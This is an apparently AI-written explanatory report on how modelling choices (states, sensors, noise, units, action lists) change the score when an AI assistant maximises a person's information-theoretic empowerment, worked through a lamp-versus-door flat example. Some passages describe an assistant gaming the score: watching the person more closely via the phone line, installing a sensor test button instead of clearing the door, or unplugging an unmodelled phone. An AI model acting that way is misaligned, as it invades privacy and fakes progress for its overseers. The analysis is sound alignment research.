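# How modelling choices decide what human empowerment protects when an AI maximises it

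## What empowerment measures and why an assistant might maximise it

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. In information theory, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the later state of the world, measured in bits. An agent that can bring about either of two distinguishable results at will has one bit of empowerment, an agent with four such results has two bits, and an agent whose actions make no difference has zero. The idea comes from research on how animals and robots might choose what to do when they have no particular task. Several artificial intelligence researchers now propose that an AI system that helps a person (an assistant) should act to raise or preserve that person's empowerment. This approach is attractive because the assistant seems to need no knowledge of what the person wants. However, somebody has to write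 a description of the world in which the assistant can count the person's options.

### Actions as messages

The definition of empowerment goes back to *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which divided an agent's world into its sensor, its actuator (such as a motor or a hand) and everything else. The agent's actions change the rest of the world, and its sensor registers the change before it acts again. The paper treated this loop as a communication channel, like a telephone line on which noise may alter the signal. The message is a sequence of actions over several time steps, the channel is the world, and the received signal is the state that the sensor registers after the last step. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes empowerment as the number of bits that an agent's behaviour can "broadcast" into the future. An agent has influence if an observer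 who saw only the final state could work out which actions it had taken, and has none if the final state would have been the same whatever it did.

To put a number on this one needs entropy, mutual information and channel capacity, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define in an introduction to the subject. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at it:

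H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, sixteen equally likely outcomes have 4 bits, and a guaranteed outcome has none. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a lamp that is on three evenings in four has about 0.81 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals, on average, about another. For actions A and a later state S it is the uncertainty about the state, less the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known:

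I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose a person sets a two-position wall switch by tossing a fair coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, knowing the switch's position removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If the lamp goes on and off at random, regardless of the switch, the mutual information is 0. If it follows the switch nine times in ten, the mutual information is only 0.53 bits.

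These figures depend on the person's habits as well as on the wiring. Someone with a perfect switch who leaves the lamp on three evenings in four transmits 0.81 bits rather than 1, although the switch gives this person exactly the same control. Channel capacity takes habit out of the matter. It is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, which for the perfect switch is 1 bit, reached when both positions are equally likely. The empowerment of an agent in state s is then

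E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s)

where A is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and Sₙ is the state that the sensor registers after n steps. The number n is the horizon.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the distribution that achieves the maximum a device for scoring the state. The person isn't expected to act according to it, and no goal appears in the formula. Effective empowerment drops the maximum and is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) contrasts it with "potential" empowerment, the maximised quantity. In this report, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

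### Counting outcomes

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the formula reduces to a count. Knowing the actions then leaves no uncertainty about the later state, so H(Sₙ | A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(Sₙ). Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that: it picks one action sequence for each reachable outcome and gives every one of these sequences the same probability. With K distinguishable outcomes the entropy is log₂ K, and so

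E(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes reachable in n steps)

Empowerment depends on how many different outcomes an agent can produce, so extra actions increase it only if they lead to new outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions that all end in the same perceived result has no control at all. In their first example, an agent on an infinite grid senses its position and, at each step, can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences of moves but lead to only 61 different cells (2n² + 2n + 1 for n steps), so the agent's five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere on the grid.

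Walls make empowerment vary from cell to cell. In a maze of ten by ten cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). When Klyubin and colleagues lengthened the horizon to ten steps, the high-scoring cells were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. The calculation has no separate terms for walls, corridors or dead ends, which affect it only by putting cells out of reach. This is the main reason the measure looked so general to its inventors.

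The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the capacity when actions have uncertain results, because counting outcomes is then not enough. It starts with a probability distribution over action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose results differ most from the average.

Klyubin and colleagues, in the original definition, let the agent choose its whole sequence of actions in advance and counted only the final state. A later definition by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues lets the person react to events along the way and scores the whole trajectory, so two visibly different routes to the same final state count as two. This version never gives a lower figure than the original. The examples below use the original definition.

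### From an agent's own drive to a person's options

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a rule of behaviour for animals and robots, rather than assistants, that would work without instructions for each situation. They noticed that many apparently different drives favour having more options. Chimpanzees with high status have a wider choice of mates, people with money can engage in more activities, and good Othello players prefer, other things being equal, positions that leave them more legal moves. Their rule was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." An agent that follows it works out the empowerment of the states it could move to and heads for those with higher empowerment. Salge and colleagues make the same point with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it.

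Salge and Polani (2017) turned work on empowerment towards people in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws order a robot not to harm human beings or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect its own existence, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani agreed with the aim of these laws but thought a robot could not apply a word like "harm" when human lawyers argue about what it covers. They proposed that the robot instead choose its actions to maximise three channel capacities. To protect itself, it maximises the capacity from its own actions to its own sensors. To stay at a person's service, it maximises the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high when the robot responds reliably to what the person does. To protect the person, it maximises the capacity from the person's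 actions to the person's own sensors, which is human empowerment.

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is lower when the robot stands right beside the person, because the robot's body is in the way. When the robot is far from both the person and the beam, its exact position makes no difference. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when the person is close enough to use the gap. Both behaviours follow from counting the places the person can reach, without any written rule about lasers or politeness in narrow spaces.

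An option raises the empowerment score even if no one ever uses it. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, which may value being able to jump but never do so. If its footing is uncertain, maximising empowerment moves it away from the edge, because it can no longer be sure of not falling. Once an agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect and its empowerment is zero, so an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment has a built-in reason to keep the person alive, without a separate penalty for death. Salge and Polani add that they do not consider their heuristics a complete account of ethical behaviour in robots.

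### The case for maximising it

The argument for such an assistant starts from problems with the usual plan, in which the assistant infers the person's goal from behaviour and then helps with it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people act against their own stated goals, do not always know what their goals are, and change their minds. They may not even have a consistent set of preferences to infer. A wrong inference can be worse than no help, because the assistant then works competently towards something the person does not want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also decline to rely on knowledge of a person's actual goals, though they would replace the capacity with a measure built on a list of possible goals.

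*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly settle on B, open only that door and leave the person stuck. A robot that computes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person to fit through, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The measure therefore excludes options that the person cannot use and options that duplicate others, without any information about where the person is going.

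The positive argument for maximising empowerment is that options serve many goals at once. Health, money, freedom of movement and a working telephone are useful to people who agree on almost nothing else. An assistant that protects such things is useful to nearly everybody, and remains useful to people who change their minds. It also leaves the person in charge. Du and colleagues imagine somebody in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end or clear a path, but only clearing the path leaves the person free to turn round. The assistant needs only a model of what the person can do and perceive, and of how the world responds, rather than a list of human values. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have already trained a coding assistant on an objective of this kind in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*.

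Under certain assumptions, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that effective empowerment over a sufficiently long horizon sets a lower bound on the (squared) reward that people obtain on average. An assistant that increases effective empowerment therefore raises this lower bound. The people in the proof may have a range of goals, and they choose better actions more often than worse ones without being perfect. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable in the long run and that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the model, so no state is worth more than any other when averaged over all the people the assistant might serve.

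The argument for maximising empowerment is about the ordinary case, in which the assistant's list of candidate goals is long or wrong. In that case the argument seems strong to me, insofar as it concerns how useful options are. Du and colleagues themselves found goal inference preferable when the list was short and contained the right goal, and nobody in this literature claims that empowerment beats accurate knowledge of what a person wants.

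The argument's next step, from the usefulness of options to their number in bits, is weaker because the formula gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight.

### The lamp and the door

A small example shows what that equal weight can do. An assistant looks after a flat where one person lives. It can arrange the flat in one of two ways, and then it does nothing more. In the arrangement LAMP, the person can set a lamp to any of 16 levels, including off, in one step, but the furniture blocks the front door and the phone. In the arrangement DOOR, the lamp's level is fixed, but the person can open the front door in three steps, call a relative in two, do both, or do neither. The score depends only on the lamp's level, whether the door is open, and whether the person has made the call. The horizon is five steps, and the result of every action is certain, so the counting rule applies.

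In LAMP, the door stays shut and the call is not made, but the lamp can end at any of its 16 levels. A person who resets it at every step has more than a million sequences to choose from, but only the final level counts, so the score is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In DOOR, five steps are just enough to open the door and make the call, which gives four possible outcomes: neither, the door alone, the call alone, or both. The score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant therefore chooses LAMP, which scores two bits higher because it has four times as many outcomes.

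Hardly anyone would choose to live there, but the arithmetic is correct, and so is the choice if all states are equally worth wanting. The model contains 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations of lamp, door and call. A person equally likely to want any of them can reach 16 with LAMP but only 4 with DOOR. The result is absurd because people care a great deal about being able to leave or call for help, and very little about the difference between the ninth and tenth levels of a lamp.

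The verdict depends on the representation, which is the whole set of modelling choices behind the score. Here the designer gave the lamp 16 states and the door two, although an open door leads to a street, a shop and a doctor's surgery. The designer also chose the sensors, the readings in which a result must show up to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats a sensor as a selection of the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control, and here the selection includes the lamp's brightness but leaves out anything the relative might say. Salge and Polani noted in 2017 that the choice of human sensors in the model makes a big difference to which of a person's capacities the robot will protect. The designer chose the actions too, so the person can set the lamp to any brightness in one step, while the door takes three. The remaining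 choice is the horizon, which Salge and Polani regard as the central free parameter of the computation. With a horizon of five steps, the person in DOOR has just enough time to open the door and make the call, but not to go anywhere.

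## How the choice of states and sensors changes the score

The arrangement LAMP won because the model gave the lamp 16 levels, so an obvious remedy is to describe the lamp less finely. That works in this flat, but describing the door or the phone less finely would have the opposite effect. We begin with changes of description that have no effect.

### Changes that make no difference

Renaming the states does not change the score. Mutual information depends only on the probability of each outcome after each action, and these probabilities are the same whether the designer labels the lamp's levels with numbers or letters. Klyubin and colleagues saw this as a strength, because a measure that does not depend on what actions and states mean can apply to any agent. This is also why the lamp's 16 levels score as much as 16 friends the person could visit.

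Adding a detail that no action affects is usually harmless too. If the model recorded the colour of the wallpaper, LAMP would still have 16 outcomes and DOOR four. Klyubin and colleagues tested this by placing an immovable box on their infinite grid. The box blocks some paths, so an agent close to it can reach slightly fewer cells in five steps, and its empowerment falls from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. The scores were identical whether or not the agent's sensor reported the box's position, because that reading never varies and so carries no information about what the agent did.

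There is an exception when results are uncertain. Suppose that the relative is at home on half of days, at random, and that the model counts a call only if someone answers. Not calling always leads to "no call", and calling leads to "no call" half the time. The capacity of the phone is then only 0.32 bits, which the person would reach by calling on two days in five (the outcome has 0.72 bits of entropy, of which 0.40 are due to chance). The door still contributes 1 bit, so DOOR scores 1.32.

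Now let the model also record whether the relative is at home. The person has no influence over this, but it explains why the same action has different results. The phone is worth a full bit on days when the relative is in and nothing on other days, which averages half a bit. DOOR now scores 1.5, although the person can do exactly what they could before. Klyubin and colleagues note in a footnote that knowing the state of a channel may increase its capacity.

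According to Salge and colleagues, average empowerment is lowest when the calculation ignores the current state of the world, higher when it uses a rough idea of that state, and highest when it uses the exact state (any of these may be equal). An assistant's ignorance about the world therefore lowers the score in the same way as a real lack of control. Salge and colleagues leave open how an agent should tell random states from states it models badly. This could matter a good deal for an assistant, which will probably model objects such as lamps better than people such as relatives.

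### Merging outcomes

A state abstraction is a rule f that treats several detailed states as one. Recording the lamp only as "on" or "off", for example, merges 15 levels into a single state. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits what such a rule can do:

I(A; f(S)) ≤ I(A; S)

The reason is that the information in the detailed state splits into two parts:

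I(A; S) = I(A; f(S)) + I(A; S | f(S))

The last term is the information the detailed state still gives about the person's actions once the merged state is known, and it cannot be negative. Since the inequality holds for every way of choosing the actions, it also holds for the maximum, so merging can never raise empowerment. In a deterministic world, this follows from counting, because sorting 16 outcomes into groups cannot produce more than 16 groups.

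*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) shows when an abstraction preserves the score and limits how much can be lost when it doesn't. The paper is a working draft, and its author discloses that a language model helped draft the proofs, but the results used here are short and follow from standard identities. In a deterministic model, the score stays the same only if the abstraction keeps all the reachable outcomes distinct. Otherwise, the loss is at most the greatest uncertainty about the detailed state that can remain once the merged state is known. For the lamp, "on" could mean any of 15 levels, so the loss is at most log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. The score actually falls by 3 bits, from 4 to 1.

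An error that always goes in the same direction can still mislead an assistant that compares arrangements, because it may lower one arrangement's score more than another's. The following scores are all for the same flat, with the same person and actions and a horizon of five steps.

| What the model records | LAMP | DOOR | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp at 16 levels, door, call | 4 bits | 2 bits | LAMP |
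| Lamp in 4 bands of brightness, door, call | 2 bits | 2 bits | Tie |
| Lamp on or off, door, call | 1 bit | 2 bits | DOOR |
| Door and call only | 0 bits | 2 bits | DOOR |
| Lamp on or off, door | 1 bit | 1 bit | Tie |

If the designer divided the lamp's brightness into five bands instead of four, LAMP would score higher, by 2.32 bits to 2. The designer's choice between four and five bands therefore determines whether the person can leave home.

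Describing the door more finely has a similar effect. Suppose the model distinguishes a closed position and seven open positions, and the person can choose any of them in the same three steps. DOOR then has 8 × 2 = 16 outcomes and ties with LAMP at 4 bits. With one more open position, DOOR scores higher. The assistant would then choose the better arrangement for a poor reason, because the angle of a door matters about as little as the ninth level of a lamp.

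Csaky shows that whether one score can safely stand in for another depends on how much the gap between them varies across the options. Modelling the lamp as only on or off lowers LAMP's score by 3 bits and leaves DOOR's unchanged, so the gap varies by 3 bits. An assistant that maximises the coarse score can therefore fall up to 3 bits short of the best detailed score, and by choosing DOOR it falls 2 bits short. (Csaky proves this for scores between 0 and 1, but the proof uses only addition and subtraction, so it also holds for bits.) Comparing the two scores for the chosen option alone would not reveal the problem. DOOR scores 2 bits under both descriptions, yet the two descriptions rank the arrangements differently.

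The reversal isn't peculiar to this flat. The following derivation is this report's own and does not come from the papers cited. Suppose two deterministic arrangements, X and Y, share no outcomes and have at least two each. If we merge all of Y's outcomes into one state and leave X's alone, Y scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits and X scores at least 1 bit. Merging X's outcomes instead gives Y the higher score. So for any such pair, the choice of description can put either arrangement ahead, whatever the original scores were. Both need at least two outcomes because an arrangement with only one scores zero under every description and can never come out ahead.

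LAMP and DOOR share one outcome, in which the door is shut, nobody has called, and the lamp is at the level where DOOR keeps it. The argument still works because each arrangement also has outcomes that the other lacks. It fails only when one arrangement includes every outcome of the other. Suppose the assistant could move the furniture so that it blocked nothing, and that the lamp starts at the level where DOOR would have kept it. In five steps, the person could combine any lamp level with an open door, a call, or neither, which makes 48 outcomes. The person could also open the door and call, with no time left to adjust the lamp, which makes 49. The score is log₂ 49, or 5.61 bits. The person can reach every outcome of LAMP and DOOR here, so this arrangement scores at least as high as either of them however the states are merged.

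An assistant that adds options without removing any does not lower the person's empowerment score, however its designer has grouped the states, at least in a deterministic model. When the assistant adds some options and removes others, the grouping can affect whether the score rises or falls.

Treating all of an arrangement's outcomes as the same can be a sensible design choice, even if it looks perverse in the proof. Leaving the lamp out of the model does this to LAMP, and it is the most sensible description in the table. That judgement depends on a belief about what matters to the person who lives there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle is. A designer who agrees will merge the positions of the dust, and so will rely on the kind of knowledge about human wants that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

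Treating every state as distinct also causes problems. The most detailed description includes trivial differences, such as where dust lies, and control over these can outweigh control over everything else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which a board of switches that is useless for every candidate goal scores 9 bits, while an interface that lets the person achieve any of those goals scores 3.70. If every sequence of actions leaves a distinct trace in the record, all situations get the same score.

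### Continuous quantities, noise and units

A designer who models continuous quantities such as brightness, temperature and position as real numbers does not have to decide how many levels each has, but the score may then be infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so if a person could set a dimmer to an exact value and a sensor could read it exactly, a single setting could carry any amount of information. Salge and colleagues point out that real systems always have some noise, which keeps the capacity finite, but that a deterministic computer model has no natural noise level.

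One way to handle continuous states is to round them, but Salge and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, an agent on a line can move 0.2 in either direction at each step, and the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can move to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can move to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has no empowerment. The difference comes from the rounding, since the line itself is the same at both points. By the same arithmetic, if a person can change the thermostat by 0.2 degrees and their assistant rounds the temperature to whole degrees, the assistant would keep the room at 20.5 degrees rather than 20.

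The usual alternative is to add noise. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, note that when every action leads to an even slightly different state, empowerment takes its maximum value everywhere. They therefore add a little random noise to deterministic simulations, and interpret it as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the sensor for the same reason. Noise acts as a gradual form of merging, because two outcomes hardly count as different when the distance between them is small compared with the noise.

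The simplest case is the Gaussian channel, in which the sensor reads S = A + Z. Here A is the strength of the action and Z is noise that follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance N. The action needs a limit as well, since a person who could act with unlimited strength could overcome any noise. The usual limit is that the average of A² must not exceed a number P, called the power. The capacity is then

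C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

The formula follows from the definition of mutual information. For a given variance, a continuous variable has the greatest entropy when it follows a bell curve, and this entropy is ½ log₂(2πe × variance). The reading has a variance of at most P + N, and the noise has a variance of N. The capacity is the reading's greatest possible entropy minus the entropy of the noise, which is ½ log₂((P + N)/N).

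Suppose a continuous dimmer replaces the 16-level lamp, and the person's power over it is P = 15. If the light sensor has a noise variance of 1, the dimmer is worth ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits and LAMP ties with DOOR. With a variance of 4, the dimmer is worth 1.12 bits and the assistant chooses DOOR; with a variance of ¼, it is worth 2.97 bits and the assistant chooses LAMP. Fitting a more precise light sensor could therefore lead the assistant to block the front door. Raising the assumed power has a similar effect. With P = 255 and a noise variance of 1, the dimmer is worth 4 bits, as the 16-level lamp was.

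Any invertible change of units leaves the capacity the same, provided that the designer converts the noise too. Suppose a person can move about one metre in either direction (P = 1 m²) and the position sensor has a noise variance of N = 1 m². The capacity is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. In centimetres, both P and N become 10,000 and the capacity is still 0.5 bits.

The result is different if the designer first chooses the units and then adds noise with a variance of 1, which is easy to do in a simulation that has no noise of its own. In metres the score is again 0.5 bits, but in centimetres it is ½ log₂ 10,001, or 6.64 bits. If the model contains several quantities, adding the same noise to each sets their relative weights. One metre of movement then counts as much as one unit of brightness, and switching from metres to centimetres makes movement count for far more. The choice is even harder to see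 in systems that compute the Gaussian capacity in coordinates learned by a neural network, which have no physical units, as *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) does.

*C-STEP* (2026) argues that noise is less of a concern if it is the same in every state, because it then subtracts the same constant from every state's score and the states with the highest empowerment remain the same. For a single quantity read by one sensor, the formula above confirms that the ranking is unchanged, since greater power gives a higher score at any noise level. However, the derivation in *C-STEP* leaves out the noise's own contribution to the spread of the readings, so it is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions. The argument also does not help with the flat, where noise in the light sensor lowers the dimmer's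 score but not the door's or the phone's.

Rankings can also change when a person controls several quantities at once and has to divide limited power between them. Each quantity contributes ½ log₂(1 + gain × power) bits, where power is the share it receives and gain measures how strongly it responds to power compared with the noise. For example, a person might control one quantity with a gain of 16 in one place, and two quantities with a gain of 4 each in another. If the total power is 1, the first place scores 2.04 bits and the second 1.58. If it is 15, the first scores 3.96 bits and the second 4.95. The ranking changes at a total power of 3. A quieter sensor can cause the same reversal, because only the ratio of power to noise matters.

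Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor, controlled by a program that always moved towards higher empowerment. With a low power limit, the pendulum swung itself up and balanced upright. With a higher limit, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the position where it hangs straight down, and the pendulum stayed there. They interpret this to mean that a strong agent can reach all the relevant positions from the bottom without careful manoeuvres. They say they chose this kind of limit, which caps the average squared strength of actions, because it makes the calculation tractable, and that fixed upper and lower bounds would suit a robot's arm better. A cap on the average probably doesn't describe a person's limits any better than it describes a robot arm's.

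Several researchers respond to these difficulties by asking for consistency. Salge and colleagues advise fixing the rounding scheme in advance instead of refitting it to each state. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), who want to measure the empowerment that AI systems get per joule of energy, argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that comparisons are meaningful only if researchers state their coarse-graining, noise and horizon. They describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark rather than universal. This is good practice, and it would prevent someone from judging LAMP by one description and DOOR by another. But every row of the table above already applies one description to both arrangements, and the results still conflict from row to row, so consistency alone doesn't determine which description a designer should use.

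### Whose sensors read the result

The original definition of empowerment measures influence on a sensor's reading, and sensors also merge states. A camera that covers only the hall gives the same picture whatever happens in the kitchen, and effects that the sensor misses add nothing to the score. If all the person's influence on the reading passes through the state of the world, the data-processing inequality applies again, so reading the outcome through a sensor can lower the score but cannot raise it.

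Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with a second version of their box, which the agent could push. When the agent sensed only its own position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. When it also sensed the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes instead of 61. Two routes to the same cell now counted as different if they left the box in different places. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent could tell more states of the world apart but could not bring about any more of them than before.

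The change also affects behaviour. An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to approach the pushable box if it can see the box, and is otherwise indifferent to it. The agent has a reason to keep away from an immovable box whether or not it can see it. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer could steer an agent by calculating its empowerment over only some of its sensors, such as a location sensor for an agent that should move around.

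An agent that maximises its own empowerment can use its own sensors. When an assistant maximises a person's empowerment, the actions are the person's, and the designer has to decide how to observe the results of those actions. Salge and Polani chose the person's own sensors. The designer could also use the assistant's sensors, or use the full state of the assistant's model instead of sensor readings.

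Measuring the outcome through the person's senses usefully ties the score to what that person can perceive. If the person in the flat is blind, LAMP scores 0 bits, while DOOR keeps its 2 bits because the person can feel the door and hear the phone. The assistant would also have a reason to look after the person's glasses or hearing aid, since the score falls when the person can no longer perceive what they have done. However, the score leaves out effects that people care about but do not perceive within the horizon. It counts the act of posting a letter but not the comfort the letter gives a distant friend, and it leaves out the protection that a vaccination gives.

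If the sensor reads the full state, the score covers the friend and the vaccination, as long as the model represents them, but it does not depend on what the person perceives. Under the original definition, which fixes the actions in advance, a blindfolded person in DOOR would still score 2 bits, so the assistant would have no reason to leave the lights on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version assumes that the person observes the full state, so a blindfold would not lower the score there either.

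The assistant's own sensors are the practical choice, since they supply the data it has. Suppose it has a light meter that distinguishes the 16 levels and a camera that shows the front door, but no access to the phone. LAMP scores 4 bits and DOOR only 1, because the assistant cannot detect private calls. If somebody then connects the assistant to the phone line, DOOR rises to 2 bits, even though the person has gained no new option and has lost some privacy. An assistant that could choose its own sensors might therefore raise its estimate of the person's empowerment by watching the person more closely. Csaky would restrict such systems to the distinctions that a task needs and that somebody has authorised, and accepts that deciding which distinctions qualify is a normative question.

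The data-processing inequality also requires the person's actions to affect the reading only through the state of the world, and an assistant might violate this condition. Csaky notes that an agent that can write directly to its own observations gains control over them without gaining any over the world. If the door sensor in the flat had a test button, the person could switch its reading between "open" and "closed" while the door stayed shut. The score would count this as 1 bit of control over the door, even though the door did not move. An assistant looking for the easiest way to raise the score might provide the button rather than clear the door.

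In later experiments, which Salge and colleagues describe, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment itself to select the sensors. The agent was again on an infinite grid, this time with a marker substance whose concentration fell with distance from the centre. It had several sensors at positions relative to its body, and it perceived only which of them detected the highest concentration. A program that imitates natural selection then searched for the arrangement of sensors that gave the highest four-step empowerment.

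The best arrangement of sensors depended on where the agent started. At the centre, their positions made little difference. Several cells away, the sensors clustered around the centre, giving the agent its rough position in two dimensions. Farther out still, they worked more like a compass, giving only a direction. The program had no built-in concept of location or direction, so this is an impressive demonstration that the measure can adapt to its surroundings. But Klyubin and colleagues had to apply a small penalty for each sensor, because otherwise the search could add sensors without limit, and they had to specify where the agent would start. A designer who used this method for a person's assistant would face the same two decisions, and the method would choose the sensors that registered the most control, whether or not the person had any use for it.

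## Whose actions are counted, and which ones

The channel has sensors at its receiving end and the action set at its sending end. The action set lists the actions the person can take in the model. The designer decides what the list contains, how much a single action achieves, and how the person chooses among them. In a home with several people, the designer also decides whose actions count.

### What the list contains

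Adding an action can never lower empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including those that ignore the new one. A new action can raise the score only if its effect differs from that of every existing action and every random choice among them. A duplicate action therefore adds nothing, and neither does tossing a coin to decide whether to open a door, since the person can already open it or leave it shut for certain.

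If a model leaves out an action, its empowerment score omits every capacity that depends on that action. Suppose the phone in the flat works only by voice, and the model's list of the person's actions includes walking, pushing, grasping and turning things, but not speaking. (In LAMP, the furniture still keeps the person out of earshot of the phone.) DOOR now has two outcomes, door open and door shut, and scores 1 bit instead of 2. The model still records whether a call has taken place, but no listed action can change that record. An assistant using this model could therefore unplug the phone without lowering the score.

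Mistakes like this seem most likely when the person has a disability and the designer has copied the list of actions from somebody else. The following examples are inferred from the formula, not from experiments. If the list is too long, it may include stepping over a high threshold even though the person uses a wheelchair. The model then counts the street as already within reach, so the assistant gains nothing by laying a ramp. If the list is too short, it may omit the speech or eye movements that someone uses to operate every device in the home. The assistant can then remove those devices without lowering the empowerment it measures. An accurate list gives the assistant a good incentive to lay the ramp, because the ramp adds outcomes that the person could not reach before.

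The size of each action matters too. The original lamp could go to any of its 16 levels in one step. Suppose instead that each step moves it up one notch, down one notch or not at all. Starting from off, the person can reach n + 1 levels in n steps, so LAMP scores log₂(n + 1) bits and reaches 4 bits after 15 steps. At the horizon of five steps it scores log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, still more than DOOR. If each notch takes two steps, the person can reach only three levels, so LAMP scores 1.58 bits and the assistant chooses DOOR. With one notch per step, an assistant could also add almost a bit to LAMP's score by leaving the lamp at half brightness. From level 8 the person can reach the 11 levels from 3 to 13, which is worth 3.46 bits.

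Klyubin and colleagues also tried using empowerment to select an agent's actuators, as it had selected sensors in their simulated evolution. Salge and colleagues report that the search did not clearly favour any arrangement, and that many different ones reached the maximum score. The agent could make full use of almost any set of actuators by finding suitable sequences of actions, whereas its sensors had to fit the information available in the world. Empowerment would therefore give a designer little help in deciding which actions belong on a person's list.

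Limits on computation can also shorten the list, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe a method called impoverished empowerment, which keeps a limited number of sequences, those that contribute most to the score, and builds longer sequences from where these end. When several sequences lead to the same state, it keeps one of them. In a deterministic world, every distinct outcome contributes equally to the score. When the furniture in the flat blocks nothing, for example, the person has 49 possible outcomes. If the method keeps 16 sequences, they could all lead to different levels of the lamp, leaving out the door and the phone, and the score would be 4 bits, as it would for any other 16 outcomes. Salge and colleagues note that a little noise biases the method towards sequences that end farther apart, but how far apart they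 are depends on the designer's units.

### What a person could do and what they actually do

Capacity is calculated as if whoever chooses the actions is, as Salge and colleagues put it, "free to act". An option counts even if the person doesn't know about it, can't plan it or never wants it. Suppose entering a four-digit code counts as one action, and only one of the 10,000 codes opens the front door. The door's capacity is 1 bit even for a person who has never learned the code, because it is calculated as if they entered the right code half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

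Effective empowerment scores the person's actual behaviour, so someone who knows the code and goes out on half of days gets the full bit, while someone who types codes at random gets about 0.0015 bits. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore has a reason to tell the person the code, while one that maximises capacity has none. Heitzig and Potham similarly object that a robot that maximises capacity ignores people's mistakes and beliefs, and would offer as many options as possible, even more than a person can cope with.

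Scoring actual behaviour can also solve the lamp problem. Suppose the person uses only two of the lamp's 16 levels, off and one favourite, equally often. LAMP is then worth 1 bit. If the same person goes out on half of all days and, independently, calls the relative on one day in seven, DOOR is worth 1 + 0.59 = 1.59 bits, so the assistant leaves the door clear. The 14 unused levels add nothing to the score, so the designer doesn't have to merge them.

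But options that people rarely use also count for almost nothing. An emergency exit that someone uses one time in a thousand is worth 0.011 bits. A hall light that the same person switches off one evening in a hundred is worth 0.08 bits, about seven times as much, so an assistant that could keep only one would keep the light switch. Each is worth 1 bit when measured by capacity.

If the model's current state records whether there is a fire, the emergency exit can be worth 0 bits even while the building burns. A person who always takes the exit in a fire, and never otherwise, is perfectly predictable in both situations, so their actions add no information beyond what is already in the state.

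Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the same effect for goals. If a person's goal is known and they pursue it in a fixed way, their actions generate no information, however well they succeed. The score for actual behaviour is above zero only if the goal is uncertain or the person acts partly at random. A person who pursues one of N goals in a fixed way can generate at most log₂ N bits, whatever the capacity of their surroundings. An assistant that maximised this score would get a higher one from an erratic person than from a decisive person with the same options.

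The choice between the two scores often changes which situation ranks best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Any of the outcomes might be the goal, and the person took the action most likely to reach it. Actual behaviour averaged 0.497 bits, 85% of the average capacity of 0.585 bits, but the two scores agreed on the best state in only 57.8% of environments. Most disagreements were probably close, since the best state by actual behaviour ranked on average at the 98.3rd percentile by capacity. The test also favoured agreement because every outcome was useful to the person, unlike the lamp's 14 unused levels.

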